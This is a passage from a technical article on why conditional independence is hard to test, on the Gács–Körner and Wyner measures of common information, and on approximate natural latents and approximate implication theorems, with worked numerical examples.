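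The t-test, which compares the sample mean with its standard error, fails badly on such distributions. Romano (2004) notes in *On Non‐parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t‐test, and Related Problems* that for most nonparametric models, the test's worst-case probability of a false rejection is one at every sample size. If the uncontaminated values in the example above are spread evenly between 0.99 and 1.01, a typical sample of 1,000 has a mean about 5,000 standard errors from zero, so the t-test rejects even though the true mean is exactly zero.

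Conditional independence is untestable for a different reason, since some alternatives are far from every null distribution. Shah and Peters give an example, Q, in which C is uniform between −1 and 1 and independent of the pair (A, B). That pair is uniform over two squares, one with both values between 0 and 1 and the other with both between −1 and 0. Under Q the average of AB is 1/4.

Let P be any conditionally independent distribution with values in the same range, at total variation distance δ from Q, and let f(C) and g(C) be the means of A and B given C under P. The proof compares the averages of (A − f(C))(B − g(C)) under the two distributions:

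- Under P, conditional independence makes the average zero.
- Under Q, A and B average zero whatever C is, so the average is that of AB plus that of f(C)g(C). The first is 1/4. The second is at least 1/4 − 4δ, because f(C)g(C) and AB have the same average under P, and each of these averages differs by at most 2δ between P and Q.
- The product lies between −4 and 4, so its averages under P and Q differ by at most 8δ.

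Hence 1/2 − 4δ ≤ 8δ, so δ is at least 1/24. Contamination of less than about 4 percent within the same range therefore cannot make Q conditionally independent.

A distribution can also be many bits away from conditional independence and still be undetectable. Suppose A is standard normal, B is A plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.01, and C is independent of both. The KL divergence between this distribution and the nearest one in which A and B are independent given C is 6.6 bits in either direction. By the theorem, no valid test has power against this alternative.

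The test fails because of mixtures of null distributions. Suppose someone randomly picks one of the codes for writing A into C, keeps it secret, and draws the whole sample with it. A test with level α rejects with probability at most α for each code, and therefore also on average over the codes. But to anyone who doesn't know the code, the late digits of C look like pure noise, and the sample is practically indistinguishable from one drawn from the dependent distribution. The test therefore has no power against that distribution. In technical terms, the *convex closure* of the null hypothesis, which consists of all such mixtures and their limits, contains the alternatives.

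Relaxing the null hypothesis to approximate conditional independence doesn't help. The hypothesis "A and B share at most 0.01 bits given C" includes every conditionally independent distribution, so a test of it has to control its false positive rate over a larger set of distributions, and the theorem still applies.

### Bounds from one side

Untestable properties sometimes allow a confidence statement in one direction. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, uses the number of *modes*, or peaks, of a density as an example. Data can support the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that a density has at least three modes, but not that it has at most three, because any density may have further bumps too small to detect in the sample.

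Donoho's procedure starts with a confidence region around the observed distribution. With 10,000 observations, for example, there is at least a 95 percent probability that the observed cumulative frequencies are all within 0.0136 of the true ones. The analyst then finds the smallest number of modes of any distribution in the region. If the true distribution is in the region, it has at least that many modes. The method works because the number of modes is lower semicontinuous, so a small change to a distribution cannot remove clear modes.

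Whether a property is testable also depends on what we require of a test. Devroye and Lugosi (2002) show that one can decide whether a density has a single mode, which seems to contradict Donoho, but they require only that the decision be wrong finitely many times as the sample grows. An analyst never knows whether the last error has already happened, so this criterion gives no confidence level at any particular sample size.

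As with the number of modes, data can bound ordinary mutual information from below but, if the variables are continuous, not from above. The lower bound works because sorting the values into a finite number of boxes can only lose information, and slight shifts hardly change the probabilities of well-chosen boxes. Data cannot give an upper bound because A and B may share all their digits after the thirtieth. Conditional mutual information given a continuous C has no useful bound in either direction, since dependence may lie only in the late digits of A and B, and apparent dependence may disappear once the late digits of C are known.

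### Assumptions that make a test possible

If C takes finitely many values, testing within each value is enough, as described above. Conditional independence can also be tested if the analyst knows the distribution of A given C, as in an experiment where the researcher set the treatment probabilities. The analyst can then draw artificial values of A for each record from that distribution and check whether the real values are more closely related to B than the artificial ones. He et al. show that knowing certain conditional means of A and B given C exactly is also enough. Their test uses these means and has valid level at every sample size and, with suitable settings, power approaching one against every fixed alternative. The test is very conservative, but it shows that the impossibility comes entirely from having to estimate those means.

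When nobody knows the conditional means, one can assume that they are easy to estimate. The *generalised covariance measure* (GCM) of Shah and Peters relies on this. The analyst fits one regression f̂ that predicts A from C and another, ĝ, that predicts B from C, using any method, and multiplies the two prediction errors for each record:

Rᵢ = (aᵢ − f̂(cᵢ)) · (bᵢ − ĝ(cᵢ)).

The test statistic is

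T = √n · mean(R) / sd(R),

where sd is the standard deviation. Under conditional independence T is approximately standard normal, so a test at the 5 percent level rejects when |T| exceeds 1.96.

The main condition is that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors, measured against the true conditional means, shrinks faster than 1/n:

n · MSE(f̂) · MSE(ĝ) → 0.

It is enough for each error to shrink faster than 1/√n, provided some milder conditions also hold, mainly that each error vanishes when weighted by the noise variance of the other variable. For the level to hold uniformly over a class of null distributions, the errors must shrink uniformly over that class.

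The product appears because each Rᵢ is a product of two sums, each consisting of true noise plus a regression error. Under conditional independence, the terms that contain noise average out, leaving the product of the two regression errors. This shifts T by at most √(n · MSE(f̂) · MSE(ĝ)) when the noise has variance 1. With 10,000 observations and mean squared errors of 0.001, the shift is at most 0.1 and the false rejection rate at most 5.1 percent. With mean squared errors of 0.01, the shift can reach 1 and the false rejection rate 17 percent. If the errors stayed at 0.01 while the sample grew to a million, the shift could reach 10, and the test would nearly always reject.

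Such accuracy is possible when the conditional means are smooth enough. Shah and Peters require β/(2β + d) ≥ 1/4, or equivalently β ≥ d/2, for at least one of the two conditional means, where d is the number of conditioning variables and β is roughly the number of derivatives the function has. With one conditioning variable, even some functions with kinks qualify, but with ten, the function needs about five derivatives.

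No fixed sample size is enough to keep the test's false rejection rate at 5 percent for all smooth functions. In one simulation, Shah and Peters set both conditional means to exp(−C²/2) · sin(aC), a wave that oscillates faster as a grows. For each sample size of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, they found a value of a at which the test rejected a true null hypothesis more than 5 percent of the time.

The GCM also detects only dependence that produces a nonzero covariance on average over C. Testing whether the prediction errors are fully independent can give false alarms. For example, if A and B are each C times their own independent noise variable, they are conditionally independent given C, but their prediction errors are dependent because both tend to be large when C is large.

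### Why kernel tests fail in practice

Conditional independence tests often give false alarms even on ordinary data, where one variable is rarely hidden in the thirtieth digit of another. To find the cause, He and colleagues studied the *kernel-based conditional independence test* (KCI). A kernel is a function that measures how similar two values are. KCI also predicts features of A and B from C and checks whether the prediction errors vary together, but it uses a kernel on C to compare records with similar values of C. The kernel's *length scale* determines what counts as similar. With an infinite length scale, KCI is almost the same as the GCM.

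The length scale matters when dependence changes sign. In one design, C is standard normal and the noise terms of A and B have correlation sin(βC). This correlation changes sign as C varies and averages to zero, so the GCM cannot detect the dependence. KCI can detect it if the length scale suits the speed of the oscillation.

Regression error causes false alarms. The article *Why testing conditional independence is so hard?* shows that the average product of the prediction errors at a given value of C equals the true conditional covariance plus δ_A(C) · δ_B(C), where the δs are the errors of the two fitted regressions. Under conditional independence the covariance is zero but the product of the δs usually isn't, so the test falsely detects dependence.

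He and his colleagues measured the effect in simulations where A was a cosine and B an exponential function of C, plus a little noise. C had three coordinates. In each of 100 runs, they fitted the regressions on 200 records and ran the test on another 200, at a nominal level of 5 percent.

| Design | False rejections | Missed dependence |
|---|---|---|
| A and B depend on the same coordinate of C | 21% | 0% |
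| A and B depend on different coordinates | 10% | 8% |

With 100 runs, 21 percent is far more than chance would produce if the true rate were 5 percent. The excess at 10 percent is less certain. The rate is higher in the first design because both regressions err along the same coordinate, which makes their errors more strongly related.

More training data reduced false rejections. In a version with one conditioning variable and 500 runs, the test falsely rejected too often at some length scales with 200 training records, but not at any of them with 1,000. More test data make the problem worse if the regressions stay the same. The rejection threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the part of the statistic that comes from regression error doesn't, so the test eventually rejects almost surely. Choosing the length scale for maximum power can also increase false rejections, because with poor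 regressions it tends to select the scale at which their errors look most like dependence.

The same thing happened with photographs of faces. An earlier study had tested whether a region of the face, such as the eyes, carries information about age beyond what the rest of the face shows. It used a network already trained on a large image collection and found no evidence of extra information, with p-values above 5 percent. He and colleagues retrained the same network from scratch, which made its age predictions less accurate, and the p-values dropped for every region. Since the faces were the same, the drop came from the less accurate regression.

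Newer tests reduce the problem, but the theorem still applies to them. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, published in 2026, presents a kernel test for data that arrive over time. If the estimated conditional means are accurate enough, the test's excess false rejections stay limited over a finite period. On several benchmarks, it made substantially fewer false rejections than earlier methods.

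### Testing for a small defect

With discrete variables, exact independence can be tested, but it may be the wrong thing to test. Two independent fair bits with 1 percent contamination can have a mutual information of 0.00007 bits, as calculated earlier. With 80,000 records, a standard chi-squared test at the 5 percent level would reject independence about 80 percent of the time. The rejection would be correct, but it would be no use to someone who only needs the dependence to be small.

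A first step is to leave a gap between the hypotheses. *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel, 2025) studies tests that distinguish a conditional mutual information of zero from one of at least b, where either answer is acceptable in between. If all three variables take d values, the paper's bound on the number of samples grows like d^(7/4)/b, apart from logarithmic factors, while learning the whole joint distribution takes on the order of d³ samples. For d = 100, d^(7/4) is about 3,200 and d³ is a million. If A and B are single bits and only C takes d values, the bound grows like d^(6/7) for large d. It therefore grows without limit as C approaches a continuous variable, as one would expect from Shah and Peters's theorem.

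The difficulty of testing also depends on how departure from conditional independence is measured. *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (2017) points out that the hardest cases at total variation distance ε from conditional independence have a conditional mutual information of only about ε². A test that must detect a small total variation distance may therefore have to detect a much smaller conditional mutual information.

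A *tolerant test* relaxes both hypotheses and decides whether the defect is at most a or at least b. For contaminated data, a should be at least as large as the defect that contamination alone can produce, which is up to 0.091 bits for single bits at ε = 0.01. Tolerance can require many more samples. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) considers the simpler problem of testing whether an unknown distribution over k outcomes is close to a given one. Distinguishing exact equality from a difference of at least some fixed distance takes on the order of √k samples. If the test must also accept any distribution within half that distance, it takes on the order of k/log k. For a million outcomes, ignoring constants, this raises the number of samples from 1,000 to about 72,000. These figures are not for conditional independence, but an analyst can always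 run a tolerant test of conditional independence on finite variables by learning the whole distribution and calculating the defect.

Causal discovery methods often assume a gap between independence and dependence instead of testing for one. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Meta-Dependence in Conditional Independence Testing*, describe *λ-strong faithfulness* for normal variables. It requires every partial correlation (the correlation left after accounting for the conditioning variables) to exceed λ in size unless the graph implies that it is zero. A test then only has to distinguish zero from values larger than λ in size. But the simulations described earlier showed that near-violations of faithfulness are common even in small graphs, so this assumption may well be false.

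The procedures also differ in which error they limit:

| Procedure | Error it limits | Error it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test within each value of a discrete C | Claiming dependence that is absent | Missing dependence |
| GCM or KCI with accurate regressions | Claiming dependence that is absent | Missing dependence |
| Donoho's lower bound | Claiming too many modes | Claiming too few |
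| Tolerant test on finite variables | Both, if the defect is at most a or at least b | None between a and b, where either answer counts as correct |

Someone who wants to rely on approximate conditional independence needs protection against missed dependence, and the first two rows don't provide it. A test may fail to reject because it had too little data.

For continuous variables, a limited guarantee of this sort is possible. Shah and Peters show that, with accurate regressions fitted on separate data, the average of the Rᵢ estimates the average conditional covariance of A and B with an approximately normal error, so an analyst can put a confidence interval around it. With 10,000 observations and a standard deviation of 1, the interval extends 0.02 either way, so an estimate of 0.005 would support the claim that the covariance is below 0.025 in size. An analyst can therefore confirm this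 approximate property from data, but it is much weaker than a bound on conditional mutual information, since the covariance is exactly zero for the sin(βC) design.

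## Variables that two observations share

The tests discussed so far condition on a variable in the data. Often the variable that would explain a dependence is missing from the data, and the modeller has to postulate it. Such a variable is called a *latent variable*, or latent for short. For example, two thermometers in the same room show correlated readings, and the obvious explanation is the room's temperature, which neither shows exactly.

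Two models can make the same predictions about both thermometers and still use different latents. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask in *Natural Latents* when a latent in one model is guaranteed to be a function of the latents in the other. They have in mind successive scientific theories, people from different cultures, and people and AI systems. If a human concept is a function of an AI system's internal variables, someone who knows the function can compute the concept from those variables. If no such function exists, nobody can recover the concept exactly by inspecting them. Whether this guarantee holds depends on what the two observations have in common. Information theory has two definitions of this shared information, both about fifty years old, and they can give very different amounts.

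### What both sides can compute with certainty

Suppose that Alice sees only X and Bob sees only Y. In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much the two can write down, without communicating, and be certain to agree on. Alice applies a function f to X, Bob applies a function g to Y, and the results must be equal with probability one. The *Gács–Körner common information* is the largest entropy that the agreed value can have:

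C_GK = max { H(f(X)) : f(X) = g(Y) with probability 1 }.

If both variables have finitely many values, one can read C_GK off a diagram. The diagram has a dot for each value of X and each value of Y, and a line joins x to y if the pair (x, y) has positive probability. If x is joined to both y₁ and y₂, then g must give the same answer for y₁ and y₂, because Alice, seeing x, cannot tell which one Bob sees. Repeating this argument along the lines shows that f and g are constant on each connected component of the diagram. So Alice and Bob can agree at most on which component they are in, and C_GK is the entropy of that label. For example, if X and Y both lie in {1, 2} half of the time and both in {3, 4} otherwise, and every combination within a group is possible, then there are two components and C_GK is 1 bit.

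Contamination in Huber's model can add lines to this diagram but never removes any, and a single new line can merge two components, however small its probability. Let X be a fair bit and Y a copy of it, except that with probability ε an independent fair bit replaces the copy. At ε = 0, C_GK is 1 bit. At any ε above zero, all four pairs are possible, so the diagram is connected and C_GK is 0. At ε = 0.01, the two bits still agree 99.5 percent of the time, and their mutual information is 0.955 bits. If X and Y are instead strings of 1,000 bits, the same contamination reduces C_GK from 1,000 bits to 0, but mutual information only to 990 bits.

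Contamination can also create common information if Q gives positive probability to values that neither variable takes under P. In the earlier example of two bits that are always 0 under P and always 1 under Q, Alice and Bob can both tell which distribution the observation came from, so C_GK rises from 0 to h(ε).

Gács and Körner proved that Alice and Bob cannot do better by using many independent pairs, even though error-correcting codes can overcome a noisy channel by using it many times. In *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, Yu and Tan (2022) state a version of the theorem that lets Alice and Bob disagree with a small probability. As that probability goes to zero, they can still extract only C_GK bits per pair. In *Chain Independence and Common Information*, Makarychev and Makarychev (2012) give a new proof and express the condition in terms of matrices. Alice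 and Bob can extract nothing unless the table of joint probabilities splits into blocks, which is the same as the diagram having more than one component.

Hans Witsenhausen's work from the 1970s gives a sharper limit. It uses the *maximal correlation*, which is the largest correlation between any function of X and any function of Y. Erkip and Cover (1998) trace this measure back to Hirschfeld and Gebelein. C_GK is positive exactly when the maximal correlation is 1, and seeing more independent pairs does not raise the maximal correlation. For the noisy bit at ε = 0.01, the maximal correlation is 0.99. So even with a million pairs, a fair bit that Alice computes can match a fair bit that Bob computes at most 99.5 percent of the time, which they already achieve by each reporting the first bit they see.

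A sample also cannot establish that C_GK is positive, because a pair that is missing from the sample may just be rare. *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, by Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, therefore defines a relaxed quantity that we can estimate from samples and that has C_GK as a special case.

### The simplest complete explanation

Aaron Wyner approached the question from the other side in 1975. He looked for a variable W that explains all of the dependence, so that X and Y are conditionally independent given W. Such a variable *mediates* between X and Y. There is always at least one, because X itself qualifies. The *Wyner common information* is the least information about the pair that a mediator can carry:

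C_W = min { I(X, Y; W) : I(X; Y | W) = 0 }.

C_W is the number of shared random bits per pair that two machines need to simulate a long series of pairs distributed like (X, Y) without communicating.

Both quantities also appear in a network that Robert Gray and Wyner studied. A sender delivers X to one receiver and Y to another, using one stream that both receive and a private stream for each. As Yu and Tan explain, C_W is the smallest shared stream that keeps the total of the three streams at its minimum, H(X, Y). C_GK is the largest shared stream that gives neither receiver more data than it needs for its own variable. In *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network*, de Andrade (2026) uses a learned version of this network to compress images for two vision tasks at once, and reports much less redundancy than with separate coding on six benchmarks.

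For the noisy bit, Wyner found the best mediator. Let p be the probability that X and Y differ. W is a fair bit, and X and Y are each equal to W except for independent flips with probability

a = (1 − √(1 − 2p))/2.

With p = 0.1, a is 0.053, and two independent flips at that rate make X and Y differ 10 percent of the time, as required. W carries C_W = 1 + h(p) − 2h(a) bits of information, where h is again the entropy of a biased coin. At p = 0.1 this is 0.873 bits, although X and Y share only 0.531 bits.

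Mutual information always lies between the two:

C_GK ≤ I(X; Y) ≤ C_W.

The left inequality holds because the value that Alice and Bob agree on is a function of X and also a function of Y, so X and Y share at least its entropy. The right inequality holds because any information X gives about Y has to pass through the mediator, so the mediator carries at least I(X; Y). Yu and Tan also prove that if either inequality is an equality, then both are, and that this happens exactly when the component label is a mediator.

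| ε | How often X and Y differ | C_GK | Mutual information | C_W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 1 bit | 1.000 bits | 1.000 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0 | 0.714 | 0.942 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

Contamination can raise C_W, but only by a limited amount when the alphabet is finite. To see this, build a mediator for the contaminated distribution out of three parts: a hidden label that records whether the observation came from P or Q, the best mediator for P when it came from P, and X itself when it came from Q. This gives

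C_W under P′ ≤ (1 − ε) · (C_W under P) + ε log₂ m + h(ε),

where m is the number of values of X. The last two terms are the same as in the bound on conditional mutual information.

### Natural latents

A *natural latent* Λ satisfies both *mediation*, so X and Y are independent given Λ, and *redundancy*, so either observation alone reveals as much about Λ as both together. Wentworth and Lorell use a stronger form of redundancy, in which Λ must be a function of X and also a function of Y. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives practically no information about a distant one.

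Such latents matter for translation because they are functions of every mediator. To see why, suppose that Λ equals both f(X) and g(Y), and let M be any mediator. X and Y are independent given M, so f(X) and g(Y) are too. But both equal Λ, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Λ is therefore constant given M, which means that it is a function of M.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, have different models that make the same predictions about X and Y. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latents explain all the dependence between X and Y, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, whatever else Bob's contain. No weaker condition on Alice's latent would guarantee this, because Bob might use X itself or Y itself as his latent, so Alice's has to be a function of each. The theorem proves only that a translation from Bob's latents to Alice's exists. Wentworth and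 Lorell point out that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

Real latents satisfy these conditions only approximately, so each condition needs a defect:

- The *mediation error* is I(X; Y | Λ), the dependence that Λ leaves unexplained.
- The two *redundancy errors* are I(Λ; Y | X) and I(Λ; X | Y). Each is the information that the second observation adds about Λ when one already has the first.

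Wentworth and Lorell measure redundancy by H(Λ | X) and H(Λ | Y) instead. These entropies are larger by H(Λ | X, Y), the uncertainty about Λ that remains given both observations. They suit latents that are functions of the data, but are usually infinite for a latent with a continuous distribution, such as an unknown temperature. The definitions in the list allow Λ to be partly random, and when a deterministic latent could replace it is a separate question.

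### The sum rule

The three errors are tied together by an identity that holds for every latent and every distribution for which the quantities are finite. It follows from the chain rule, by which the information in two variables is the information in one plus what the other adds. Applied to Λ and the pair (X, Y), the chain rule gives

I(Λ; X | Y) = I(Λ; X, Y) − I(Λ; Y).

Next, take the information that X and Λ together give about Y, and split it in both possible orders:

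I(X; Y) + I(Λ; Y | X) = I(Λ; Y) + I(X; Y | Λ).

Solving the second equation for I(Λ; Y | X) and adding the first makes I(Λ; Y) cancel, so that

I(Λ; Y | X) + I(Λ; X | Y) = I(Λ; X, Y) − I(X; Y) + I(X; Y | Λ).

In words, the redundancy errors add up to the information in the latent, minus the information that the observations share, plus the mediation error.

An exact natural latent exists if and only if all three quantities are equal. If all three errors are zero, Λ carries exactly I(X; Y) bits about the pair. Λ is also a mediator, so it carries at least C_W bits. C_W is therefore no larger than I(X; Y), and by Yu and Tan's result all three quantities are equal. Conversely, when they are equal, the component label is a natural latent. (If X and Y are independent, all three quantities are zero and any constant is a natural latent.) The noisy bit therefore has no exact natural latent at any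 ε above zero.

The exact version still fails if we drop the mediation condition. If both redundancy errors are zero, then for every possible pair (x, y) the distribution of Λ is the same given x, given y, and given both. It is therefore the same along every line of the diagram, and so throughout each component. Once contamination connects the diagram, any latent with zero redundancy errors is independent of both observations and therefore useless.

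An approximate natural latent survives, however. At ε = 0.01, Wyner's mediator for the noisy bit has no mediation error, and by the sum rule its redundancy errors total 0.995 − 0.955 = 0.040 bits, or 0.020 on each side. These errors are small compared with the 0.995 bits it carries about the pair. X itself is nearly as good a latent, with redundancy errors of 0 and 0.045 bits.

The same is true whenever an exact natural latent exists under P and the alphabets are finite. We can apply the function f that computes the latent from X to contaminated data as well. Mediation and redundancy are both conditional independence statements, so the earlier bound applies to each. Each error is therefore at most ε log₂ m + h(ε), where m is now the size of the larger of the two observations' alphabets.

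At higher noise levels the errors are harder to ignore. When 10 percent of the bits differ, Wyner's mediator has a redundancy error of 0.171 bits on each side, about a third of what X and Y share. Accepting some mediation error can reduce this. By the sum rule, the best latent for a given mediation error μ is the one that carries the least information about the pair. Wyner had already proposed this minimum as a relaxation of his own quantity, with I(X; Y | W) ≤ μ in place of I(X; Y | W) = 0. If we write it C_W(μ), the smallest possible total of the redundancy errors is

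C_W(μ) − I(X; Y) + μ.

*Common Information Components Analysis* (2020) reports that no formula was known for C_W(μ) for the noisy bit, but a simple construction gives an upper limit. The latent is usually Wyner's mediator but is replaced at random by a blank. When the bit flips 10 percent of the time and the latent is blank 24 percent of the time, each of the three errors is 0.13 bits.

### The trade-off for normal variables

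For normal variables the whole trade-off has a formula. Let X and Y be standard normal with correlation ρ between 0 and 1, like the standardised readings of two equally noisy thermometers. Their maximal correlation is ρ, so C_GK is zero for every ρ below 1. Wyner defined his quantity for discrete variables, and Xu, Liu and Chen (2013), in *Wyner's Common Information*, extended it to variables of any type. For the normal pair,

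I(X; Y) = ½ log₂(1/(1 − ρ²)) and C_W = ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

The best mediator is a standard normal W, which represents the true temperature. Each reading is √ρ · W plus independent noise with variance 1 − ρ.

The difference between C_W and I(X; Y) is log₂(1 + ρ), so with exact mediation the redundancy errors sum to at least log₂(1 + ρ). W attains this minimum, with equal errors on the two sides. Each error is 0.29 bits at ρ = 0.5 and 0.46 bits at ρ = 0.9, and it approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1.

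The error grows as the readings become more alike because the second reading then reduces the variance of W by a larger factor. One thermometer leaves W with a variance of 1 − ρ, and a second reading divides that variance by 1 + ρ, which is nearly 2 when ρ is near 1. Halving the variance of a normal variable reduces its entropy by half a bit, no matter how small the variance already was.

At ρ = 1 the readings are identical, X itself is a natural latent, and all three errors are zero. So the smallest redundancy error under exact mediation rises towards half a bit as ρ approaches 1, then drops to zero at ρ = 1. This doesn't contradict the bound for contaminated finite variables, where the errors shrink to zero along with ε, because a correlation just below 1 means a little noise on every reading, as with rounding, and the total variation distance from perfect correlation is 1. The jump is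 also small relative to the information the readings share. At ρ = 0.999999 they share 9.5 bits, so half a bit is about a twentieth of the total.

Allowing some mediation error reduces the redundancy errors quickly at first. Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, proved a formula for C_W(μ), showing that the best latent is again normal. It leaves X and Y with a correlation of α = √(1 − 2^(−2μ)) instead of making them independent. In 2026 a series of posts called *Gaussian Natural Latents* applied this result to natural latents. Putting the formula into the sum rule gives the smallest redundancy error that both sides can have at once:

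r = ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + α)).

For ρ = 0.9, where the readings share 1.198 bits, some points on this curve are as follows.

| Correlation left (α) | Mediation error | Redundancy error on each side | Information in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.463 bits | 2.124 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.068 bits | 0.274 | 1.677 |
| 0.474 | 0.183 | 0.183 | 1.381 |
| 0.7 | 0.486 | 0.080 | 0.873 |
| 0.9 | 1.198 | 0 | 0 |

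The redundancy errors fall by two fifths when the latent leaves 0.068 bits, about 6 percent of the dependence, unexplained. At the other end of the table, the latent has no redundancy error only because it carries no information.

The middle row minimises the largest of the three errors. Setting r equal to the mediation error gives α = ρ/(1 + ρ), and the error at that point is

½ log₂((1 + ρ)²/(1 + 2ρ)).

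This is 0.085 bits at ρ = 0.5 and 0.183 bits at ρ = 0.9, and it approaches ½ log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.21 bits as ρ approaches 1. No latent, normal or otherwise, can bring all three errors below this bound, because Sula and Gastpar's formula is a minimum over all latents. For example, if two readings have a correlation of 0.9, no latent can keep all three errors at or below 0.1 bits.

### Coins, dice and many components

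The half bit also appears outside the normal case. Wentworth and Lorell offer the unknown bias of a die as an intuitive example of an approximate natural latent, since two long runs of rolls give nearly the same estimate of it. Suppose, more simply, that a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the coin is flipped in two runs of 1,000. The runs are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. But the second run doubles the sample, which again halves the variance of the estimate, so it adds about half a bit of information about the bias. This is the redundancy error, and longer runs do not reduce it. For a six-sided die, which has five free probabilities, the error is about 2.5 bits on each side.

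A coarser latent has a smaller redundancy error but explains less. In a worked example, Wentworth and Lorell use the median of the first run as the latent, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. Someone who sees only the second run can nearly always tell which did, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. But the two runs share about 3.9 bits, and the median accounts for only 0.94 of them, which leaves a mediation error of about 2.9 bits.

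Observations usually have many components, and a latent has to divide its information among them. For normal vectors, one can always change coordinates so that each component of X is correlated with only one component of Y. Sula and Gastpar show that the best latent reduces all the strong correlations to the same level α and carries no information about pairs whose correlation is already below α. Suppose two pairs have correlations of 0.9 and 0.3. If the modeller tolerates enough mediation error for α to be 0.5, the latent carries information about the first pair only. It begins to include the second when α falls below 0.3.

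*Gaussian Natural Latents* predicts from this that as two observers move apart and their correlations weaken, the concepts they share should lose whole components one at a time instead of gradually blurring. So far, this prediction follows only from the Gaussian model. The same post acknowledges that the world is "not even approximately jointly Gaussian", so the numbers above illustrate what can happen but are not estimates for any actual pair of a person and an AI system.

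The sum rule doesn't depend on normality, and every pair of observations has some trade-off curve of this kind, even when nobody can write it down. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives a method for checking whether a given distribution has a good approximate natural latent. The method computes a latent whose errors are within known bounds of the best that any latent could achieve. If those errors are large enough, no good natural latent exists.

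## Theorems whose premises hold only approximately

The translation theorem for natural latents has exact premises. If Λ is both a function of X and a function of Y, and M mediates between X and Y, then Λ is a function of M. In practice each premise is likely to fail by at least a few hundredths of a bit, and the exact theorem then guarantees nothing.

The same difficulty affects any theorem of the form "if these defects are zero, then that one is zero". Kenig and Suciu (2018), in *Integrity Constraints Revisited*, call the search for an approximate version the *relaxation problem*. They look for a factor λ, the same for every distribution, such that

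defect of the conclusion ≤ λ × (sum of the defects of the premises).

If the data are a clean distribution plus contamination at a known rate ε, such a factor is unnecessary. The conclusion held exactly before the contamination, so the earlier bound of ε log₂ m + h(ε) applies to it directly. A relaxation is useful when we have measured the premises' defects, or assumed limits on them, but don't know what the clean distribution is or whether there is one.

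### What the chain rule gives

Suppose that A is independent of B, and that A is independent of C given B. Then A is independent of C. This implication relaxes with λ = 1, because adding a variable never reduces information, and the chain rule splits the total:

I(A; C) ≤ I(A; B, C) = I(A; B) + I(A; C | B).

If A and B share 0.01 bits, and A and C share 0.02 bits once B is known, then A and C share at most 0.03 bits.

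The translation theorem relaxes in the same way. The information that X gives about Λ, when one already has M, is H(Λ|M) − H(Λ|X, M). By the inequality above, with M as a condition throughout, this is at most I(X; Y | M) + I(X; Λ | Y, M), and the last term is at most H(Λ|Y). So

H(Λ|M) ≤ H(Λ|X) + H(Λ|Y) + I(X; Y | M).

If each of the three errors is 0.01 bits, the conditional entropy of Λ given M is at most 0.03 bits. The best guess of Λ from M is then wrong at most 1.5 percent of the time, because its error rate is at most half the conditional entropy in bits.

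This bound needs the stronger form of redundancy, in which H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y) are small. It is not enough for the weaker errors, I(Λ; Y | X) and I(Λ; X | Y), to be small. Appending ten random coin flips to Λ leaves both of these errors unchanged but adds ten bits to H(Λ|M), because M contains no information about the flips. A latent with only the weaker property must therefore be replaced by one with the stronger property before the translation theorem is useful. Whether such a replacement always exists turned out to be a hard problem.

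### Databases and graphs

Kenig and Suciu's interest in relaxation came from databases, where designers rely on rules such as "the postcode determines the city". This rule is a *functional dependency*, and its defect is the conditional entropy H(city | postcode). Another kind of rule is conditional independence. If a table pairs every teacher of a course with every textbook for that course, teacher and textbook are independent given the course. A conditional independence is *saturated* if it involves every variable in the table.

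If all the premises are of these two kinds, every valid implication relaxes. When the conclusion is a functional dependency, its defect is at most the premises' total defect. When it is a conditional independence, its defect is at most n²/4 times that total, where n is the number of variables, or 25 times for a table with ten columns. The factor n²/4 arises because the chain rule splits a conclusion about two groups of variables into one statement for each pair of variables across the groups. There are at most n²/4 such pairs, and each statement's defect is at most the premises' total. Kenig and Suciu leave open whether a factor of 1 is always enough.

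The proof also shows that the exact implication can be checked by trying only distributions with two equally likely outcomes. These distributions differ only in which variables take the same value in both outcomes, so ten variables give 1,023 cases. This shortcut can fail for other kinds of premises. For example, "if X and Y are independent, they are independent given Z" holds for every two-outcome distribution, but it is false when X and Y are fair coin tosses and Z records whether they match.

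The independences implied by a causal graph also hold approximately when the graph's basic independences do. If the variables are listed with causes before effects, the graph implies that each variable is independent of all the earlier ones given its direct causes, which gives one basic independence per variable. The *d-separation* procedure finds every other independence the graph implies. Kenig (2021), in *Approximate Implication with d-Separation*, proves that the defect of each independence found this way is at most the sum of the basic defects. With 20 variables and basic defects of 0.001 bits each, every implied independence holds to within 0.02 bits. The factor of 1 on the sum is the best possible, since in some networks the defect equals the sum. If the premises are instead independences with no conditioning variable, Kenig proves a factor equal to the number of variables on one side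 of the conclusion times the number on the other.

These results are useful for anyone who learns a graph from data, where the basic independences never hold exactly. But they require upper bounds on the basic defects, and for continuous variables, getting these bounds from data requires further assumptions.

All the proofs so far use only *Shannon's inequalities*, which amount to saying that conditional entropy and conditional mutual information are never negative. Every implication that follows from these inequalities alone has a finite factor. Kenig and Suciu prove a general upper limit of (2ⁿ)! on this factor for n variables, which is about 21 trillion for four variables. The largest factor they know to be necessary is 3, so the true worst case could be anywhere in between.

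### An implication with no linear bound

Some true implications do not follow from Shannon's inequalities, and these can fail to relax at all. Kenig and Suciu give one with four premises:

- C and D are independent given A.
- C and D are independent given B.
- A and B are independent.
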